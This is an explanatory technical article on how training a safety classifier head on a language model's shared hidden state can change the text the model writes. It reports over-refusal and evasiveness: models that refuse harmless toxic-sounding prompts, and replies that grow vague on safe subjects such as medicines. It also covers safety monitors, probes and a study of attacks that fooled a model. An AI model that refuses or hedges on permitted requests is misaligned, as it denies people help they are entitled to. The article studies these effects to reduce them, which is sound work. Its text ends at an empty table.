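# Interference between safety labelling and text generation in language models that share one hidden state

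## How one hidden state comes to serve two tasks

A large language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and computes a probability for every word that could come next. Companies that offer such models to the public also need to know whether the text going in or coming out is dangerous. They usually use a classifier, a program that in this case labels text "safe" or "unsafe". One network can process the text for both tasks, and two small output layers then use the result, one to predict the next word and one to label the text so far.

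Sharing one hidden state between labelling and text generation saves a good deal of computation. But if training for the labelling task adjusts the shared part of the network, it may also change what the model writes. A chatbot might become vague about medicines or reluctant to discuss chemistry, even though nobody trained it to refuse anything. Researchers disagree about whether this is a serious problem and how developers should prevent it.

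### From text to hidden state to output

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds information from earlier tokens to a token's vector. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes stacks of 12 to 96 layers or more. The stack is the trunk, and the vector it outputs at each token position is the hidden state, h. In a left-to-right model, the h at a given position depends only on the text up to that position.

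The language model (LM) head turns h into a prediction. It holds an output vector for every token in the vocabulary. To compute a token's logit, it takes the dot product of that token's output vector and h, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. In an example from a later draft of the textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the" after "So long and thanks for", with smaller probabilities for other words. To write text, the program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again.

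A safety head is a second, much smaller layer on the same h. In its simplest form it has a single vector w and a constant b, and it computes

p(unsafe) = σ(w · h + b),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Xuan, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *ShieldHead*, used a small multi-layer network in place of w and attached it to the last hidden state of existing chat models, beside the LM head. It produces a new score after every token. In their illustration the score is 0.1 after the first word of a reply, "No", and reaches 0.9 at the word "poison".

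### The joint loss and the weights it reaches

Training uses a number called the loss to measure how wrong the output is. For generation, the loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the textbook's example, it is 0.82 if the next token is "all" and 1.11 if it is "the". For safety labelling, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. A head that has learned nothing gives each label a probability of 0.5, so its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training starts at exactly that value in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a safety classifier, because its developers set the head's initial weights to zero.

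The gradient of a loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction, many thousands of times. The software computes the gradient backwards, from the loss through the layers that produced it, so a loss can adjust only the weights used to compute it.

Joint training minimises

L = L_gen + λ L_safe,

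where L_gen is the generation loss, L_safe is the safety loss, and the loss weight λ sets how strongly the safety loss counts. The two terms reach different weights:

| Weights | Gradient from L_gen | Gradient from λ L_safe |
|---|---|---|
| LM head | yes | no |
| Safety head | no | yes |
| Trunk | yes | yes, unless the developer blocks it |

The trunk therefore follows the sum of two gradients, with the safety gradient multiplied by λ. At λ = 0 it trains like the trunk of an ordinary language model. The one exception to the table is that some models use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the bottom and to hold the output vectors at the top. In those models, the safety gradient can reach the output vectors through the input side.

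In *DIRECTOR*, Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022) trained a model of this kind by alternating batches of ordinary text with batches of labelled text and letting both losses update the whole model. Their best safety model used a loss weight of 0.2. Its classifier head scores every candidate for the next token at once, whereas the simple safety head above scores only the text so far.

A developer can block the safety gradient in two ways. The first is to place a stop-gradient, or detach, between h and the safety head. It passes h forward unchanged but replaces the gradient with zero on the way back, so L_safe trains only the safety head. L_gen may still train the trunk, in which case the safety head has to adapt to a changing h. The second is to freeze the trunk while the head learns, so that the h for a given text stays the same throughout. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear,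 trained on the hidden states of a frozen model. ShieldHead resembles a probe, since Xuan and colleagues used the chat model as a ready-made feature extractor and trained only the head.

### Why developers want one state for both jobs

The usual alternative is a guard model, a separate network trained only to label another model's inputs or outputs, which has to process the conversation a second time. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 post by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, puts the extra computation at about 25% when a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, screens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar figure, 23.7%, for the first generation of classifiers and roughly 1% for their successor. In the newer system, a linear probe on the model's own hidden states screens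 all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a check that needs more computation. The newer system therefore uses less computation partly because it reuses h and partly because it checks most conversations only once. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI likewise uses small, fast classifiers to choose what its slower reasoning monitor examines.

Sharing a hidden state also saves memory and time. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compared small classifiers attached to the serving model with a set-up that runs a separate guard first. The attached classifiers needed 6.5 to 7.0 GB of memory in total, against 8.0 to 22.8 GB with a guard, and even the slowest of them ran more than twice as fast as the set-up with the smallest guard. Xuan and colleagues found that an eight-billion-weight Llama model took 48 milliseconds to produce one token, and their head took 0.4 milliseconds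 to score it.

Timing is another reason for the two tasks to share a hidden state. Chatbots show a reply while they are still writing it. *SentGuard* (2026) explains that a separate guard can check after every token, which requires one guard call per token, or wait for the complete reply, when it is too late to step in. (SentGuard itself checks at the end of each sentence.) If the guard writes its label as text, checking every token takes even more computation, because each label takes several tokens. A classification head avoids this extra computation. Since h at each position depends only on the text up to that point, a single pass through the network gives a label for every prefix of the reply.

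A separate guard can use the same method. HaloGuard 2.0 puts a linear head on its own network of 0.8 billion weights, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming guard with one head for the user's prompt and another for each token of the reply. These guards still require running a second network alongside the main model. Cunningham and colleagues add that a standalone classifier lags the reply by at least one forward pass (one run of the text through the network), whereas a head on the main model's states can produce its score while that model chooses the next token.

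A head of a given size takes the same compute to run whether or not its gradient reached the trunk during training. Saving compute is therefore a reason to read the safety label from h, but not a reason to train the head and trunk jointly. Joint training is justified only if it produces better labels.

### Three routes from safety work to changed text

Interference means any change in generation that the safety loss causes by acting on shared weights, whether or not anyone wants it. Safety work can also change a model's output in two other ways, and the literature often mixes them. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, list the same drawbacks for training the main model to label text and for training it to resist attacks, although a developer could do either one alone.

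Interference in the strict sense occurs when the safety loss, L_safe, changes the trunk's weights. The trunk then computes a different hidden state h for the same input, and the LM head computes different logits from it. The effect remains even if the developer deletes the safety head after training.

At run time, the safety score can also influence which token the program picks, with every weight left as it was. Arora and colleagues compute the probability of the next token x as

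P(x) = (1/Z) · P_LM(x) · P_class(x)^γ,

where P_LM comes from the LM head, P_class is the classifier head's probability that the text stays in the desired class if x comes next, Z rescales the results so that they add up to one, and γ sets the strength of the effect. One of their experiments shows this route on its own. With the trunk and the LM head frozen, an independent classifier judged 77.5% of the model's replies to toxic prompts safe, up from 60.7% for the unmodified model. The language model underneath was identical, so none of that gain is interference. A cruder version stops the reply altogether, as the system around Qwen3Guard can do when the guard flags a token.

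*Don't Walk the Line* (2025) includes Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM) in its survey of ways to steer generation with a classifier. While the model is writing, PPLM computes gradients from a small classifier and uses them to push the hidden state, h. This is a run-time method, though its use of gradients makes it easy to mistake for training. It affects only the reply in progress and doesn't change the weights, so the next conversation starts from the same model.

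Refusal examples work through L_gen. A developer adds refusals to the training text, and next-token training makes the model more likely to refuse, without a safety head. In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) trained a model's safety classifier and its refusals separately. They first froze the base model and trained only the classifier. They then paired each prompt with both a helpful answer and a stock refusal, and trained the model's upper layers with the ordinary generation loss. The classification loss never changed the generator's original weights, so the model's refusals are not evidence of interference.

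In their control run, they further trained the same base model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on the helpful answers alone, with no safety loss and no refusal examples. On XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts designed to expose needless refusals, the share of safe prompts that the model answered still fell from 94.8% to 84.8%. A rise in refusals after further training may therefore simply be an effect of that training.

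Many systems use more than one route at once, which makes it hard to tell which route caused a given behaviour. DIRECTOR combines joint training (loss weight 0.2) with classifier-weighted decoding (γ = 5 in the best safety model), and either could contribute to a bland reply. To isolate interference, one would train two models on the same generation data, one with λ = 0 and one with the safety gradient reaching the trunk, and then generate text from each model's LM head alone, with the safety score switched off. Interference is the difference between their outputs beyond the ordinary variation between training runs.

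### Four positions and two questions

There are four main views on how to handle the safety gradient:

- Train jointly: let both losses shape the trunk, because this strengthens the classifier and, as Arora and colleagues found, raises the model's error in predicting text only slightly.
- Isolate the safety gradient: Cunningham and colleagues would read the label from the existing model with a probe, or from a separately trained copy of its last layers, because training the main model to classify risks side effects and makes the safeguard harder to update.
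- Correct the gradients: let both losses train the trunk, but alter the update when the gradients conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative and a small step down one loss raises the other.
- Connect verdict and generator through a switch: Feng and colleagues make the verdict an explicit input to the generator, so that it affects the text at one visible point which an operator can also set by hand.

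Much of the disagreement depends on two factual questions. The first is whether training through the shared trunk causes avoidance, a conservative bias that makes output more generic, narrow or evasive on subjects that are actually safe. The second is whether good safety labels require changing the hidden state at all.

If a frozen trunk already supports good labels, joint training and gradient correction gain little, so isolation is the natural choice even if avoidance is rare. If training the trunk on the safety loss improves the labels a lot and avoidance is negligible, joint training is the simplest option. Gradient correction is meant for cases where the labels need a trained trunk and the training damages generation. The case for the switch depends less on how much the labels need a trained trunk or how common avoidance is, because its proponents want the verdict to change the text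 and object mainly when the change isn't visible.

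## How a safety loss can change the text a model writes

When the safety gradient reaches the trunk, it changes the hidden state h, from which the LM head computes every logit. Algebra can show which words become more or less likely as a result, but not by how much in a real model, because that depends on the training data, the loss weight and what the trunk has already learned. Most of what follows therefore derives what could happen and under what conditions. The cited experiments test single steps of the argument.

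### The push on the hidden state

Let s = σ(w · h + b) be the safety head's score, and let y be the label, with y = 1 for unsafe text and y = 0 for safe text. The safety loss is

L_safe = −[y ln s + (1 − y) ln(1 − s)].

Its derivative with respect to the number inside σ is s − y, and the derivative of that number with respect to h is w. The gradient at the hidden state is therefore

(s − y) w.

The factor s − y is the head's error. It is negative on unsafe text and positive on safe text. Training moves against the gradient, so with step size η and loss weight λ the hidden state changes by

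Δh = −ηλ(s − y) w.

On unsafe text h moves along w, and on safe text it moves the opposite way. A token v with output vector u_v has the logit u_v · h, which changes by

Δlogit_v = −ηλ(s − y)(u_v · w).

If a token's output vector is at right angles to w, its logit stays the same. If the output vector points the same way as w, the logit rises on unsafe text and falls on safe text. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses an equivalent rule for probabilities. Adding a vector to the state multiplies a token's likelihood by the exponential of that vector's dot product with the token's output vector, before the softmax rescales all the likelihoods.

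The safety loss pushes a hidden state less as the head's error shrinks, so the hidden state of a safe text that already scores 0.01 barely moves. The push is also proportional to the head's weights, w. If w starts at zero, as in HaloGuard 2.0, the trunk gets no safety gradient on the first step. Only the head changes on that step, and with equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts, the updated w points from the average safe hidden state to the average unsafe one.

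If the head instead reads the average of h over n positions, each position gets only 1/n of the push. In DIRECTOR, by Arora and colleagues, the classifier head has a separate vector for each token in the vocabulary, so the push follows the vector of the token that came next in the labelled text rather than a single direction w.

### An example with three words

Suppose the hidden state is h = (1, 0) and the vocabulary has three tokens, with output vectors A = (2, 0), B = (1, 1) and C = (0, −1). The logits are then 2, 1 and 0. The safety head has w = (0, 2) and b = 0, so its initial output is s = 0.5. Let the step size times the loss weight be 0.5. For simplicity, the step changes h directly, whereas real training changes h by updating the trunk's weights.

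If the label is "unsafe", the error is −0.5 and h moves by (0, 0.5). If the label is "safe", h moves by (0, −0.5).

| | Before | After an "unsafe" label | After a "safe" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) |
| Safety score s | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Probability of A | 0.665 | 0.592 | 0.691 |
| Probability of B | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.154 |
| Probability of C | 0.090 | 0.049 | 0.154 |

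Either update lowers the safety loss from 0.69 to 0.31. Token B's output vector points partly along w, so B could represent a word common in dangerous text, such as the name of a poison. Its logit rises by 0.5 after the "unsafe" label and falls by 0.5 after the "safe" one. A's logit stays the same in both cases, but its probability changes because the three probabilities must add up to one.

### Separating texts is different from avoiding words

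The safety loss falls when the hidden states of safe and unsafe texts become easier to separate. It contains no term for what the model writes next. Training can make h more clearly unsafe on an unsafe text by moving it closer to the states that come before dangerous words, which makes those words more likely. This happened to B in the example. A developer who relies on labels alone to make a model more careful could make it less careful on unsafe texts, where care matters most.

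PPLM, the run-time steering method from *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), produces the same effect deliberately. Lee and colleagues trained a linear toxicity probe on the last layer of GPT-2 Medium, where it reached 94% accuracy. They then used PPLM to follow the probe's gradient towards the label "toxic", which generated the toxic half of 24,576 pairs of texts. PPLM changed no weights, so the result shows the direction of the effect but not how strong it would be after joint training.

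On safe text, the safety loss pushes the other way and can do a different kind of harm. In the example, B fell from 0.245 to 0.154. Suppose the texts labelled safe include ordinary questions about medicines or school chemistry. These share many words with dangerous texts, and the safety loss can lower the probability of those words where a good answer needs them. The model would still reply, but would be less likely to name the substance and more likely to use a vaguer word. It could learn to avoid a topic this way without any refusal examples or labels on particular words.

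Experiments that deliberately move h along −w give some idea of how the "safe" direction affects harmless text. When Lee and colleagues subtracted their probe vector from the last layer, the toxicity score of GPT-2's replies fell from 0.453 to 0.245, while its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, here on Wikipedia text) rose from 21.7 to 23.6. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, did the same with four models, and in all of them toxicity fell and prediction error rose. The average loss per token rose from 1.94 to 2.72 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 3.08 to 3.19 in GPT-2. These figures are not estimates for joint training, because the researchers chose the size of the shift and no generation loss counteracted its effects. They do mean that we can't assume the "safe" direction is neutral for harmless text.

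### How closely the safety direction lines up with words

The size of the effect depends on the dot products u_v · w, which seem to be substantial for toxicity. Yang and colleagues passed each of their four probe vectors through the model's LM head, and the top tokens were mostly swear words and slurs, although Llama's list also contained fragments such as "en" and "kommen". Particular words often make a comment toxic, but whether a text gives usable instructions for a weapon depends less on any single word, so the dot products for that label might be much smaller.

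Studies of steering suggest that how closely a concept's direction in h aligns with output words varies a great deal. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) finds that adding a direction to h changes the output roughly as that direction's projection through the LM head predicts. Steering by continent, a concept that aligns well with output words, raised the target probability by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Steering by concepts related to parity (whether a number is odd or even) typically changed it by less than 0.01.

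Many directions can also detect the same thing. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) compares two directions that both separate fake from real items almost perfectly. They are about 83 degrees apart, and both are nearly at right angles to the direction used to intervene on the model. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts probes to directions with a strong effect on later computation, and their median accuracy falls only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes therefore get part of their accuracy from directions that hardly affect the text, but most of that accuracy is also available from directions that do affect it. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) reports that directions useful for detecting a concept can often steer it too, but warns that directions for detection and steering can be very different.

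Early safety steps may change the text more than later steps do, for the same movement of h. For truthfulness and sentiment, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) finds in every model tested that the best steering direction differs from the best probe and lies closer to the difference between the two class averages. When a head starts at zero, its first w is that difference, and w later turns towards the direction that best separates the classes. The claim about safety steps is an inference from these two other concepts.

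An observation in *SafeKey* (2025) is consistent with the idea that a safety loss can change the text a model writes. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned reasoning models with two linear safety heads on the last-layer states and let the gradient through to the trunk. Using their new losses from the start could harm ordinary language modelling, so they added them only after 60% of the training. But they added a second new loss at the same time as the safety heads' loss, so any harm may not have come from the heads.

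If a chat model has already learned to refuse, a hidden state that looks unsafe may lead to "Sorry", so the words aligned with w may be refusals rather than names of poisons. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds that steering a model along its harmfulness direction can produce refusals, although the model represents the two separately. In such a model, an "unsafe" label would make refusal more likely and a "safe" label less likely, which is what most developers want. Zhou and colleagues' safety heads worked in roughly this way. Their training text included safety reasoning about harmful requests, and adding the heads alone reduced harmful replies at all three model sizes, even though the researchers discarded the heads before use. So the derivation predicts a shift in whichever words align with w, not avoidance specifically, and these words can differ between a base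 model and a chat model.

### Spillover from one text to another

Real training changes weights, and every text passes through the same weights. Let θ stand for all the trunk's weights and J(x) for the matrix of derivatives of the hidden state on text x with respect to θ. By the chain rule, one safety step on x changes the weights by

Δθ = −ηλ(s − y) J(x)ᵀw.

The hidden state on another text x′ then moves by about J(x′)Δθ, which is

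Δh(x′) ≈ −ηλ(s − y) J(x′)J(x)ᵀw.

The product K = J(x′)J(x)ᵀ measures how much the hidden states at x and x′ depend on the same weights in the same way. If they share no such dependence, K is zero and a training step on x leaves the hidden state at x′ unchanged. Similar contexts have a large K, so their hidden states move together, whether or not x′ has a safety label.

The three-word example is the special case in which x′ is x and K is the identity matrix. In general, K also changes the direction of the push, so h moves along Kw and a token's logit changes in proportion to u_v · Kw. On the labelled text, the score still moves the right way for a small enough step, because w · Kw is then a squared length and cannot be negative. On other texts, the score may move the wrong way.

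The formula comes from a standard way of analysing neural networks. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) uses a Taylor expansion to prove a version for output probabilities, in which the matrix K is called the empirical neural tangent kernel. K stays almost constant in very wide networks trained with very small steps. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also finds it fairly stable in an experiment with images of handwritten digits. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same approximation to language models, provided fine-tuning keeps the weights close to their starting values. A large λ or a long training run may move the weights too far for the one-step formula to be reliable.

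*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of refusal training, measured K in language models using 25 toxic prompts, 25 that only sound toxic (such as how to "kill", or stop, a Python process) and 25 ordinary ones. K was particularly large between the toxic and toxic-sounding prompts, and it stayed large throughout fine-tuning. Consistent with this, models trained on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals rejected more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded toxic. Early in training, the probability of a refusal reached about 10% even for a question about how hurricanes form.

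Those refusals came through the generation loss, so they are not interference in the strict sense. But K is a property of the network, not of the loss, so a safety label on a violent text would presumably affect the Python question for the same reason. The effect would be a movement along Kw rather than a refusal.

A violent text labelled unsafe moves its harmless neighbours towards the unsafe side, and a neighbour labelled safe moves them back. The strongest pushes towards the safe side come from harmless texts that the head still scores as dangerous, because their errors are the largest. These texts will often be on sensitive subjects. Through K, a few of them also move other harmless texts on the same subject that were never in the labelled data, so correcting a few borderline cases might affect a whole topic.

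Lu and colleagues' remedy shows that separating the two kinds of text inside the trunk can also have the opposite result. Before the refusal training, they froze the later layers and trained the lower and middle ones with a loss that pushes the hidden states of toxic and toxic-sounding prompts apart. This reduced K between the two groups, and refusals then spilled over much less. On OR-Bench, a set of toxic-sounding prompts not used in the training, the share of prompts answered rose from 34% to 71% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 59% to 85% for Llama-3-8B, while safety stayed about the same. Llama lost some general ability, with its accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, falling from 45% to 39%. This is not a test of joint training, because the loss compares pairs of hidden states without a safety head and the refusals came in a later stage. But it is a good reason not to assume that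 shaping a trunk with safety labels will make the model avoid more subjects.

### Generation data pulls back

Joint training also applies the generation loss, whose gradient at h is

(average output vector under the model's probabilities) − (output vector of the actual next token).

Return to the example and suppose that the text is safe but B really does come next, as the name of a poison would in a first-aid guide. The generation gradient is (0.58, −0.85) and the safety gradient is (0, 1). Their dot product is −0.85, so the gradients conflict, and the generation loss pushes B back up. If the next token is A, the generation gradient is (−0.42, 0.15), the dot product is positive, and there is no conflict. (How often real gradients conflict is a question for measurement.)

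Over many steps the two forces can balance. Assume that the trunk is flexible enough to adjust h separately for each context. Let ρ be the number of times a context occurs in the labelled data for each time it occurs in the generation data. The combined gradient is zero when

average output vector under the model = average output vector in the data − ρλ(s − y) w.

The last term is the bias left by the safety loss. Suppose the true frequencies of A, B and C equal their starting probabilities, the text is safe, ρ = 1, λ = 0.2, and w stays fixed. Then h settles where B has a probability of 0.163, a third below its true frequency of 0.245. The head's score at that point is about 0.30, still well above the correct value of 0 for safe text. If b is −3 instead of 0, the score starts at about 0.05, and B settles at 0.233, only about 5% below its true frequency.

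So the interference should fade on subjects that the generation data covers well and that the head labels with confidence. It should persist where labelled examples greatly outnumber ordinary text on the subject, or where harmless text looks so much like dangerous text that its score stays high. If a context never occurs in the generation data, generation training can counteract the interference only indirectly, through similar contexts. PPLM needs a similar correction. According to *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (2020), it combines the classifier's gradient with a second gradient that keeps the text likely under the unmodified model.

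### Directions the LM head barely reads

The safety head could also use a part of h that has no effect on the words. Suppose h in the example has a third entry, all three output vectors have a zero in that position, and w = (0, 0, 2). An "unsafe" label now moves h from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0.5). The safety loss still falls from 0.69 to 0.31, but the three logits don't change.

Real LM heads have such directions. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that about a dozen of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small hardly affect the logits directly. They can still affect the output, because most models rescale h before the LM head reads it. If one of these entries grows, rescaling shrinks the others, and all the logits move closer together. Suppose the three-entry example rescales h to length 1 for the LM head only. After the "unsafe" label, the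 probabilities become 0.635, 0.259 and 0.106. The words stay in the same order, but the top word is less probable. Stolfo and colleagues showed that some neurons in real models work this way, changing the model's confidence but rarely the predicted token. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that removing the signal along several such directions changes confidence greatly in some cases and negligibly in others.

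Directions that the LM head reads only weakly can still affect the text if they are changed before the last layer. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) took the part of the hidden state that lies in the 5% of directions the LM head reads most weakly, and shuffled it between positions in layers 20 to 23. They then tested whether the model still preferred an answer from a supplied passage when the passage contradicted known facts. The share of cases in which it did fell from 88% to 22% for Qwen3-8B and from 83% to 65% for Llama-3.1-8B, while recall of stored facts hardly changed. Shuffling is a much cruder change than adding one safety signal, but the result suggests that training with a safety loss that places its signal in these directions in earlier layers could affect how the model uses what it has just read.

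Only the generation loss penalises movements of the hidden state that make the model's text predictions worse. Given enough training and enough generation data, the two losses together should favour a w that does little harm to generation. Early in training, though, the head learns whatever already distinguishes unsafe hidden states from safe ones, and part of that difference exists because it helps the trunk predict dangerous words.

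### What multi-task theory adds

Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, analyse a simplified version of the two-headed model. Several tasks share one module that outputs r numbers, and each task has its own output layer. For linear regression, they prove that if r is at least the number of tasks, there is a joint optimum at which every task has exactly the solution it would have if trained alone. If r is too small, the tasks must share directions and can make each other's solutions worse.

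This supports the idea that spare capacity removes interference, with some qualifications. The theorem proves that a solution without interference exists, not that training a language model will find it. Spare capacity also removes the benefit of sharing, because at that optimum the safety labels are only as good as those of a network trained just for labelling. They could still be better than those of a probe on a frozen trunk, which cannot learn new features. An LM head is also a poor match for a single regression task. GPT-2's LM head computes 50,257 outputs from the same 768 numbers, so it uses most of h, and a safety signal may have room only in the few directions that the head hardly uses.

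Wu and colleagues found that the data also matter, even when two tasks have nearly the same solution. In a simulation with r = 1, the two tasks' solutions had a cosine similarity of about 0.96, but their inputs varied along different directions. Joint training hurt the target task when the other task had few examples and helped when it had many. When the inputs varied in the same way, joint training helped. Safety datasets often consist of insults, attacks and borderline requests, which look little like ordinary generation data, so a small labelled set may be riskier than a large one. In another example from the same analysis, noisy labels for one task degraded the shared model, and giving the cleaner task more weight reduced the damage. For a model with a noisily labelled safety head, that would mean a smaller λ, which would also weaken the correct labels' effect on the trunk.

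## The case for training both heads through the shared state

Training both heads through the shared state should improve the safety labels, because the safety gradient can build features in the trunk that next-token training may leave out. Next-token training builds a distinction into the hidden state only as far as it helps predict text. Two requests can differ greatly in danger but lead to much the same next words, and the hidden state may then barely separate them. A safety head trained on a frozen trunk can only recombine the features already there.

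Supporters also expect joint training to improve the model's behaviour. Any feature that training strengthens for the classifier is also available to the LM head. If the model has already learned to answer dangerous requests carefully, a clearer danger signal in h should make it do so more reliably. On this view, joint training is partly meant to cause interference, and the generation loss keeps that interference from damaging the rest of the model's behaviour. Some results suggest that the generation loss also improves the labels.

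### DIRECTOR and its frozen comparison

Arora and colleagues built DIRECTOR in 2022 from a chat model with 400 million weights that had learned from Reddit conversations and tended to reply abusively to abusive messages. They had plenty of text labelled "toxic" or "safe", but ordinary next-token training can't make use of toxic examples because it trains the model to imitate every text. The classifier head learns from these labels during joint training and influences generation at run time, when the program weights each candidate token by P_LM × P_class^γ.

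They then prompted the model with toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions and had an independent classifier judge the replies. They tested ordinary conversation on ConvAI2, a collection of small talk, using F1, which here measures word overlap with a human's reply. They also tried the same design on two other faults, contradiction and repetition. For the frozen version, they took a finished language model and trained only the classifier head.

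| | Original model | Frozen trunk | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to toxic prompts | 0.607 | 0.775 | 0.903 |
| F1 on small talk (safety models) | 0.159 | 0.157 | 0.156 |
| Replies without contradiction | 0.770 | 0.914 | 0.921 |
| F1 on small talk (contradiction models) | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.171 |
| Repetition score (lower is better) | 74.75 | 34.27 | 22.92 |

On safety, joint training beat the frozen version by 12.8 percentage points. A separate classifier with 300 million weights, used to choose among the original model's candidate replies, scored 0.746, far below joint training. A larger model with three billion weights improved similarly, from 0.561 to 0.862. Human judges rated 107 of 150 DIRECTOR replies safe, compared with 54 from the original model. Arora and colleagues conclude that the classifier head is weaker unless the whole network trains with it.

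Their conclusion fits the safety and repetition results better than the contradiction result, where freezing the trunk lowered the score by less than one point. It also leaves open whether the head needed new features in the trunk or just more capacity. The frozen head was a single layer, and Arora and colleagues mention preliminary experiments in which extra layers for the classifier, or a few unshared layers at the top, improved its accuracy. Frozen heads also work well in several other systems. The figures 0.775 and 0.903 are scores for replies rather than labels. Joint training changes the LM head's predictions as well as the classifier's scores, so part of the gain may come from changes to the generator.

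Arora and colleagues presume that the LM head's perplexity rose slightly in some experiments because the two tasks compete for the same weights, and they think larger models might avoid the problem. They also observe that DIRECTOR's safe replies can be generic or less on topic. For example, it answered one abusive message with an apology for hurt feelings. They suggest that replying this way may be a good strategy. That may be true with an abusive stranger, but it would be a poor way to answer a patient who asks about a dose.

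The small differences in F1 don't establish how much the safety loss changed the generator. DIRECTOR's F1 is measured on text that both heads helped to choose, and Arora and colleagues found that F1 falls steadily as γ rises. The frozen version has the same language model as the original, yet its F1 is 0.002 lower. The joint version loses another 0.001, but it uses a different classifier and its trunk has had extra training on Reddit text. Separating these effects would require the jointly trained model's F1 at γ = 0, which is missing from the test results. Even that score wouldn't reveal whether the model had become vague about drugs or weapons, because ConvAI2 consists of small talk.

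The same experiments hint that the safety gradient should be fairly weak. The safest models had a low loss weight during training and a high γ during generation. (One appendix gives the chosen training weight as 0.2 and another as 0.1.) Much of DIRECTOR's safety therefore seems to come from the classifier steering generation at run time, with a fairly weak safety gradient improving that classifier.

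### Scoring words instead of whole texts

The design of the head affects which way the safety loss pushes the words. In the earlier three-word example, the head scored the whole text, and an "unsafe" label made the dangerous word B more likely. DIRECTOR's head has a separate vector c_x for each possible next token x, and it computes P_class(x) = σ(c_x · h + b_x). When a toxic text continues with x, the loss is −ln(1 − P_class(x)). A training step on h then changes the logit of x by

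Δlogit_x = −ηλ P_class(x)(u_x · c_x).

If c_x points roughly the same way as the output vector u_x, the toxic word becomes less likely, which is what the developer wants.

In *The Cringe Loss*, Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) tested a version that ties the two vectors together. It computes P_class(x) from the LM head's own logit with one scale factor a and one constant, so c_x is a times u_x. The logit of the toxic word then falls whenever a is positive. In the three-word example, with a = 1, a constant of 0, the same step size as before, and a toxic text that continues with B, the probability of B falls from 0.245 to 0.207. The probability of A also falls, from 0.665 to 0.564, because A's output vector partly lines up with B's, and the probability of C rises from 0.090 to 0.229. This calculation moves only h, although in the tied version the loss also trains the output vectors. A head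 that scores words can therefore avoid making dangerous words more likely, but harmless words with similar output vectors may still lose probability to unrelated ones.

The tied version worked almost as well as the original design. Adolphs and colleagues got 94.4% safe replies from it and 95.2% from their own run of DIRECTOR, compared with 59.4% from the starting model. On a scale of 0 to 100, F1 was 16.2 for the tied version, 16.4 for DIRECTOR and 15.9 for the starting model. Joint training coincided with a slightly higher F1 here but a slightly lower one in the first experiments, so differences this small are weak evidence of its effect on F1.

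Their own method weakens the case for a second head, because it applies the toxic examples directly to the LM head. For each token of a toxic text, it samples an alternative from the model's top predictions and trains the model to give the alternative a higher logit than the toxic token. After one round, 94.5% of replies were safe. When they repeated the training on the model's own replies, labelled by a classifier, the figure rose to 99.9%. They also used this classifier to judge the final replies, which inflates the second figure, but results from a different toxicity scorer also favoured the method.

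In all these models, the toxic examples train the trunk, which supports the general idea of joint training. But if a model can become this much safer without a safety head, the main reason to add one is to get labels. Removing the head doesn't make the replies less evasive either. In one published sample, the new model responds to an obscene message by expressing regret and then asking whether the other person has any pets.

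### SafeKey and the effect of discarded heads

SafeKey gives more direct evidence that a safety head can change behaviour through shared weights. Zhou and colleagues noticed that reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, usually start by restating the request. The next sentence either raises a safety concern or starts the task, and it tends to determine what follows. They collected 148 restatements from cases in which an attack had fooled a fine-tuned model. When they showed the same model only its restatement and asked whether the request was safe, it answered correctly 80.4% of the time, so it could often identify the danger it had failed to act on.

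They therefore gave their two safety heads different inputs. One reads the average hidden state over the request and the restatement, and the other reads the average over the restatement alone. Both predict whether the request is safe. A further loss, query-mask modelling, hides the request and trains the model to write the next sentence from its restatement. The total loss is

L = L_gen + 0.2 L_heads + 0.2 L_mask,

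with each head contributing half of L_heads. As noted earlier, the last two terms apply only after 60% of the training.

The training set has 1,000 harmful requests, whose replies include safety reasoning, and 915 harmless ones. The control model trains on the same data, but only with L_gen. The heads' labels add little new information because the replies already indicate which requests are harmful. The heads are removed before generation, so any effect they have on the text must come from changes to the shared weights.

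| | 7B model | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful replies (%)** | | | |
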